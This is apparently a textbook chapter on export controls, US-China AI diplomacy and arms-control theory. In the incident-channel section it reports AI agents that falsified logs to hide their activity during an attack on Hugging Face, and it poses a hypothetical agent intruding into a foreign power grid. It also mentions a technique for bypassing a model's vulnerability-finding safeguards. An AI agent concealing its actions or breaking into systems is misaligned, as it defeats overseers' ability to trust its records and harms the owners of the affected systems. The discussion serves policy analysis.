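One country's refusal achieves little if another sells the same thing. Supplier governments therefore coordinate their lists in four informal groups.

| Group | Origin | What its lists cover | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975, after India's first nuclear test | Reactors, enrichment equipment, nuclear material and related dual-use goods | 48 |
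| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran | Chemicals, pathogens and the equipment for turning them into weapons | 42 countries and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts, most strictly those able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, replacing the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc | Conventional arms, and dual-use goods such as electronics and some software | 42 |

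None of these groups is based on a treaty. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, write them into their own laws and decide for themselves which exports to license. A member that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty. In 2001 Russia shipped uranium fuel to India's Tarapur reactors although most of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected. Consensus also lets one member block the rest. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement has made it hard to agree on new controls. In 2024 the United States and several allies stopped waiting for consensus and added matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment to their national lists. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

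The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded the export control groups. His network bought uranium centrifuge parts from companies in several countries, and a workshop in Malaysia made thousands more for Libya. Malaysia belonged to none of the groups and had no general export control law. The controls did not stop Khan, but they pushed him into a roundabout trade that American and British intelligence eventually penetrated. Malaysia passed an export control law in 2010 and used it in 2025 to require permits for sending American AI chips onward.

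### How American controls follow goods abroad

A British dealer who buys a controlled American chip may need a licence from Washington to sell it to a customer in China, because US controls also apply to re-exports. They can also cover foreign products with American parts, if controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, known as the de minimis threshold. The threshold is usually 25%, but it is 10% for a few countries, including Iran, and zero for some advanced chipmaking equipment. A $1 million German machine containing $200,000 worth of controlled American parts, or 20% of its value, could normally go to China without an American licence, but not to Iran.

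The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts. It applies to specified goods made abroad directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose factories depend on American tools, stopped making Huawei's chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security added two more versions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says that package was meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

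Controlled knowledge can also count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese engineer on its staff, American law normally treats this as a "deemed export" to China, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States.

### Why AI chips have chokepoints

Advanced AI depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of lithography machines that print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. All three companies rely on American technology, so the United States can use the foreign direct product rule to restrict their sales. Because so few companies control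 the supply of chips, some researchers have proposed using chips to verify compliance with future AI agreements.

The Dutch government has kept extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines from China since 2019. Chinese manufacturers make AI chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. Manufacturers must therefore process twice as many wafers for the same output. However, the controls on DUV machines came later and left gaps, so Chinese factories now have at least 340 of them by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

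### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Its policies on granting those licences and on sales to other countries have changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

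In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the newest. A month later, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review licence applications case by case. The licences carry extensive conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out. A company may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves.

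The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s under licence, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

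Chinese companies rented computing time on chips they could not buy. A 2023 rule forbade shipments of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention renting out computing time. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years. Meta had about that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

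### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains its terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

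TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For Nvidia's H100, which can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, this gives:

*TPP* = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 such chips; The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed. That run would take about five months on 750 chips. The threshold therefore leaves room for ordinary business computing, and even for slowly training a model of V3's size.

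The rule still applies after delivery. A data centre that later starts renting to a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence, and centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get one. If a centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes its supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. BIS says it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing if a government tolerates evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These threats address the weakest-link problem by giving each transit country a reason to police its own data centres.

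China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A Malaysian company may indeed now need permission from Washington to rent computers in Malaysia to a Chinese customer. China has chokepoints too. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that the suspension was due to expire later in November.

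### What has reached China anyway

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The criminal case was still open in November 2026, about two years after the Commerce Department began investigating.

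Renting remote access to chips may weaken export controls as much as smuggling does. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. DePue made the claim in a post on X, which is weaker evidence than a court record.

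Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. It is hard to tell how much of this gap the controls caused. American companies spend far more, which would widen the gap even without controls. Anthropic has also accused several Chinese laboratories of training their models on its models' answers, which would narrow the gap and which chip controls do not prevent. Smuggled, rented and licensed American chips may have narrowed it too, so a small gap would not prove that compute is unimportant.

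Defenders with early access can still use a seven-month delay to repair weaknesses. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows almost threefold in that time. But the delay does not keep the capability from individuals for long, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

### Do controls speed up self-reliance?

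The US Congress may soon widen the controls on chipmaking machines. Under the proposed MATCH Act, allies would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones. After that, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict certain foreign equipment, as well as repairs and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese plants. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

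The Dutch government opposes the act, and ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Some evidence supports this. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. ASML also spends some of its Chinese revenue on the research that keeps it ahead. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, describes an American precedent. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

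Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, set goals for domestic chips. In 2025 Beijing told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Selling China more American chips might therefore not keep it dependent on them.

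Export controls can delay a rival for years even if they encourage it to build a substitute. Their value depends on whether the delay lasts long enough to matter. European companies could already build satellites in 1998, so American restrictions mostly moved sales to them. In 2019, only ASML could supply EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype but had not yet produced working chips with it, and that 2030 was a more realistic date for doing so than the official goal of 2028. If that proves right, the ban on selling EUV machines to China will have held for about a decade. The case for a wider ban on DUV machines is weaker, since China already has hundreds of them and manufacturers also use them to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

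### A control on a model: Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control directly to two of Anthropic's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), dated 12 June, the order covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Although the order did not cover Americans, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying at once. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

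The two models are the same underlying system, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to fewer customers. Anthropic said the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which all appeared relatively simple, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, an order against one company's models did little to stop foreign attackers from finding such flaws.

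On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to an Anthropic announcement that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had promised in return to report security risks and work with the government on how it releases models, and the department kept the right to reimpose controls.

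The order applied the idea behind deemed exports to a service with hundreds of millions of users. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order worked quickly because Anthropic kept the weights on computers it controlled. If the company had published them, the order could not have recalled the copies. The November chip rule later removed the standing control on model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

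### Synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order and post it to laboratories. In 2017 a skilled team of researchers in Canada announced that they had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. A supplier can therefore catch some dangerous projects before the laboratory work starts.

To screen an order, a supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The supplier also checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the material. The Australia Group's lists already cover genetic material from many dangerous pathogens, but an exporter cannot know whether an order needs a licence without screening it.

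Governments have been slow to require screening by law. At the start of 2026, no major supplier country appears to have legally required every company to screen every order. In 2024 the United States told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace that rule, but they missed the deadline. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. The European Commission proposed a general duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which still needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

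Voluntary screening has not been reliable. With the FBI's approval, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised, individually harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had sent them. Better software helps. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade screening programs, but after an update the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

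Even good screening suffers from the weakest-link problem. Suppose a buyer tries *n* suppliers, and each independently refuses a dangerous order with probability *s*. The chance that at least one accepts is:

*P* = 1 − *sⁿ*

If ten DNA suppliers each catch 95% of dangerous orders, a buyer who tries them all has about a 40% chance of getting his order filled. If nine catch every dangerous order and the tenth does not screen, he succeeds once he finds the tenth. Both cases assume that he can keep trying after a refusal. If the first company to refuse him warned the others and the police, he might get only one attempt, so sharing refusals could help as much as better screening software. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory would let him avoid screening unless the manufacturers build it into them.

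### Common parts, software and published knowledge

Export controls work best when a few suppliers make a physical product that others would need years to copy. EUV machines fit this description almost perfectly. AI chips fit it fairly well, although they are small enough to smuggle and customers can rent them from abroad. Synthetic DNA is also a physical product, but it has many more suppliers.

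Export controls are poorly suited to small drones. When Ukrainian specialists took apart an Iranian-designed Shahed-136 that Russia had used against Ukraine, 40 of the 52 components they examined appeared to come from American companies, according to a Ukrainian assessment that CNN obtained in 2023. Many such parts also go into ordinary electronics, so a control list broad enough to stop them would cover much of the world's consumer trade. The Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest limits do not help much, because they apply to systems that can carry at least 500 kg, and a Shahed carries far less. Controls on its parts can raise the price and cause delays, but buyers can usually find another distributor.

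Software is even harder to control, because copying it costs almost nothing. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. The program soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could lawfully export and scan. By 2000 the government had given up most of its encryption controls.

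In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added software for breaking into computers to their export control list. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign colleague details of a newly discovered flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted such exchanges. American rules also generally exempt published information, so a developer who posts a model's weights for everyone to download normally needs no export licence, whatever chips the developer used to train it.

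## What can diplomacy achieve without a treaty?

Export controls cannot recall software that has already spread, and they give a rival government little reason to help contain the damage. Governments can ask for that help through diplomacy, which they often conduct without a treaty, through political commitments that no court can enforce.

### The tools and their appeal

Non-binding diplomacy takes several forms:

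- A hotline is a direct link that two governments keep open for emergencies.
- In an incident notice, one government tells another about an accident that might otherwise look like an attack.
- In joint statements, or separate accounts of the same meeting, leaders record what they agree on. After President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the White House said both wanted humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
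- A code of conduct sets standards for many countries at once. Under the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 countries have undertaken to announce ballistic missile and space launches in advance.
- In unofficial or "track two" talks, scientists and former officials try out ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss. The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957, and their discussions of how to detect nuclear explosions helped prepare the test-ban treaty of 1963. Chinese and Western AI researchers have held similar meetings since 2023.

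The main attraction of diplomacy without a treaty is speed. A US treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators voting, but a president can make a political commitment in an afternoon. Leaders can also keep such a commitment secret. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The United States had removed them by the following April. A treaty would have required a public Senate debate while Soviet missiles were still in Cuba.

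Governments give up certainty when they forgo a treaty. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a political commitment, so President Trump could leave it in 2018 without asking Congress. Loose wording also lets each side claim that it agreed to something different. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they did not mean the same thing by the phrase, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

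### The Moscow–Washington hotline

In October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing urgent telegrams to a Western Union bicycle messenger. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats signed a short memorandum to set up a direct communications link, which was working by 30 August. The memorandum did not require a Senate vote or limit any weapons.

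The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters because written text gave translators time and made mishearing less likely. Each government wrote in its own language. Messages went by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup, and operators sent test messages every hour.

The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty on 8 June, the United States launched aircraft from carriers in the Mediterranean, and Soviet commanders might have thought it was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Alexei Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, and their crews could see where the aircraft went.

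*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in India's *Tribune*, argues that the US-Soviet hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. That seems right, although in their 1963 memorandum the two governments wrote only that the link was for use in "time of emergency". They adopted a fuller definition in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Sharing a definition did not guarantee that they would be honest with each other. When President Carter used the hotline to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, even though Soviet special forces had just killed its leader.

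### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber-theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. They also set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for complaints. Obama had leverage because American officials had made it known that sanctions on Chinese companies were nearly ready.

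The American security company FireEye published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It had followed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It counted about 60 active break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The pledge cannot explain the whole decline, because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking American companies. Xi was also fighting corruption in the army and bringing its hacking units under tighter central control, which probably reduced officers' side work for private companies. Some groups may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it found. It did not separate commercial theft from the espionage that the pledge allowed.

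The improvement lasted three years at most, and probably less. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported new hacking attempts against American technology and drug companies within weeks. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement's terms. A month later American prosecutors charged two men over a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems.

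The most plausible explanation is that indictments, threatened sanctions and Xi's own reforms began the decline, and the pledge helped prolong it for a while. The pledge also gave other governments a rule to cite, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted similar language in November 2015. But it contained no penalty, and its effect faded as relations between the two countries worsened.

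### The US–China talks on AI in 2026

Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, a Chinese spokesman confirmed (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). By July the two sides were reportedly planning talks for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026).

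Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results with nearly matching wording on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the same two items. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

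Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a wider purpose. He said the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That could cover use by criminals and terrorists as well as accidents.

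Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The meeting lasted an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is Xi's statement, not a joint commitment, and the account doesn't mention the incident channel or military AI. The White House had not published its own account when the Polish report *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (RMF24, 2026) appeared.

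American officials made stronger claims in spoken remarks a day later. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

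| Subject | Who has stated it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China, in writing | The two militaries are to conclude it "as soon as possible" |
| Keeping AI under human control | China, in writing, as Xi's own view | Not recorded as a joint commitment |
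| Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent, on television | Reported only |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, to reporters | Reported only |

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. This matters because Bessent described it in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. A drone that chose its own targets after a general had ordered the attack would break the first version but satisfy the second. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

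### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most concrete result of 2026, though it is unclear whether it is working yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that before either government could notify the other, it would need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, a company can wait for weeks, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, but it generally gives them 15 days and sends the report to a state office, which is far too slow for a crisis between nuclear powers.

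The two countries would next need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial notices, while a high one would exclude near misses that might warn of something worse. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson suggests that both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. The two countries could combine these proposals in tiers, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and leaders hearing only about the gravest cases.

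The channel also needs named people who will answer. China and the United States have had a defence telephone link since 2008, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Regular tests, like the hourly ones on the 1963 line, would at least show that the line was staffed.

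Triolo also thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A notice can reveal what a model can do or expose an unpatched software flaw. It can also incriminate the company that ran the agent, which may be subject to the other country's hacking laws. A limited notice could give the time, network addresses, affected systems and whether the activity had stopped, without describing how the model works. The governments could also agree not to prosecute on the basis of a notice sent promptly, though victims might object.

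Even with all of this in place, a government will sometimes prefer silence. Let *p* be the chance that the other side finds the intrusion and mistakes it for an attack, *L* the cost of its response, and *c* the cost of disclosure. Self-interest favours sending a notice when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a mistaken response would cost $1 billion and disclosure $50 million, a government should send the notice when *p*, the chance that silence leads to a mistaken response, is 10%, because the expected loss from silence is $100 million. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss is only $10 million, and the government will be tempted to say nothing. Governments are therefore most likely to use the channel to report conspicuous incidents, which the victim would have noticed anyway. Hidden intrusions, where a warning would help the victim most, need a firm duty to notify.

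### An agent inside a foreign network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Engineers in China see commands arriving from rented American servers but cannot tell whether the source is American intelligence, a criminal or a faulty test.

If the company notices and reports the incident within hours, Washington can send the addresses and times, say that the company has shut the agent down, and offer a technical contact. Chinese engineers can then check whether the commands stop and whether the details match their own records. Like the Soviet ships that could see the American aircraft in 1967, they can check the American account themselves, but their evidence is weaker. American intelligence could plant its own software in the network and blame a runaway agent, so the Chinese government would have reason to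 doubt even a true notice.

The company's own records may be wrong too. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A company in that position might honestly report that its agent had accessed one system when it had accessed ten. The first notice should therefore separate what the company has confirmed from what it assumes, and the sender should correct any errors later.

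The channel helps much less if the agent runs on a published model downloaded in a third country. No developer is monitoring the agent, so nobody reports what it does, and either government can only offer a denial. The United States and Russia have had a line for cyber incidents since 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election, and Russia went on denying that it had interfered. A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries, including Australia, whose portal an American agent entered. The leaders who signed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September wanted governments in general to report serious incidents to one another.

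### Do small steps build trust or replace limits?

Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit". Officials who have exchanged small notices may believe each other more readily in an emergency, and each side learns what the other fears when they argue over definitions. The test-ban treaty came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments, so the timing does not show that the hotline made the treaty easier to reach.

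Others worry that leaders will present a channel or a dialogue as a substitute for limits. KJZZ notes that Trump's November trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking. The Tribune's commentary objects that the bilateral channel verifies nothing and sets no standards, and warns that the two powers may eventually use it to write rules for everyone else. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, instead wants the two governments to agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do on their own, and on which development steps would slow or pause when the signs appear. She doubts that trust will come, so she wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is in each side's interest.

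A channel can replace limits only if the parties could have agreed to limits. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, refusing the channel would not have produced Wagman's agreement. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" is poor evidence against the channel, because he had resisted such rules long before it existed.

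How the governments use the channel would be better evidence. Security companies, journalists and victims will eventually uncover some serious incidents that crossed the Pacific. If ten come to light and the responsible government had already given notice of eight, including some it could have hidden, the channel is building confidence, but if it had given notice of only one, the channel is mostly symbolic. It would also be a good sign if either country passed an incident-reporting law to supply the channel with information, or if the next joint text contained a definition that outsiders could check. The sceptics would have a stronger case if officials who had been considering limits dropped them and gave the dialogue as the reason.

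## When do states agree to limit a dangerous technology?

Unlike a hotline, a treaty limit requires a government to give up capabilities that a rival might secretly keep. Two governments can therefore both want a limit and still fail to agree on one.

### Why both sides build what neither wants

Suppose states A and B can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

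| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states, A and B, both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each does better by building the technology whatever the other does. A gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and each gets 1, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3.

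Repetition can change the result. Suppose the states choose again every year, and each holds back until it catches the other building, then builds for good. Let *δ* be how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's, and *d* the chance of catching a secret builder in any one year. A cheat gains 2 points a year while undetected and loses 2 points a year afterwards, so holding back pays when:

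*d* ≥ (1 − *δ*) / *δ*

If a government values next year 90% as much as this year, an 11% chance of detection is enough to make restraint worthwhile. If it values next year only half as much, perhaps because it expects a war soon, detection has to be certain. If the technology could decide a war, so that building it secretly was worth 21 points instead of 5, even the more patient government would hold back only if it were certain to be caught. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both states will still build if each expects the other to.

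### Monitoring that reveals too much

States often refuse inspections, even though detecting violations could make restraint possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an inspector who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. Let *t* be the level of monitoring, measured as the chance that it exposes secret arming. It has to be at least *t*min, or the first state will cheat. It also has to be no more than *t*max, because beyond that point the watching state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other than keep the agreement. A deal therefore needs a *t* such that:

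*t*min ≤ *t* ≤ *t*max

No level of monitoring works if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. For example, if a 40% chance of detection is needed to deter cheating, but anything above 25% would expose the inspected state to attack, the two states will keep arming even though both would gain from stopping.

An agreement needs more monitoring when a state can build the weapon quickly, when the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, or when it looks like civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides have many. States will accept less monitoring if the sites that inspectors must visit hold other secrets. If spies and satellites can provide enough monitoring by themselves, the inspected state does not have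 to open any sites.

Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Inspections thorough enough to convince the United States would also have helped Saddam Hussein's enemies find him. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

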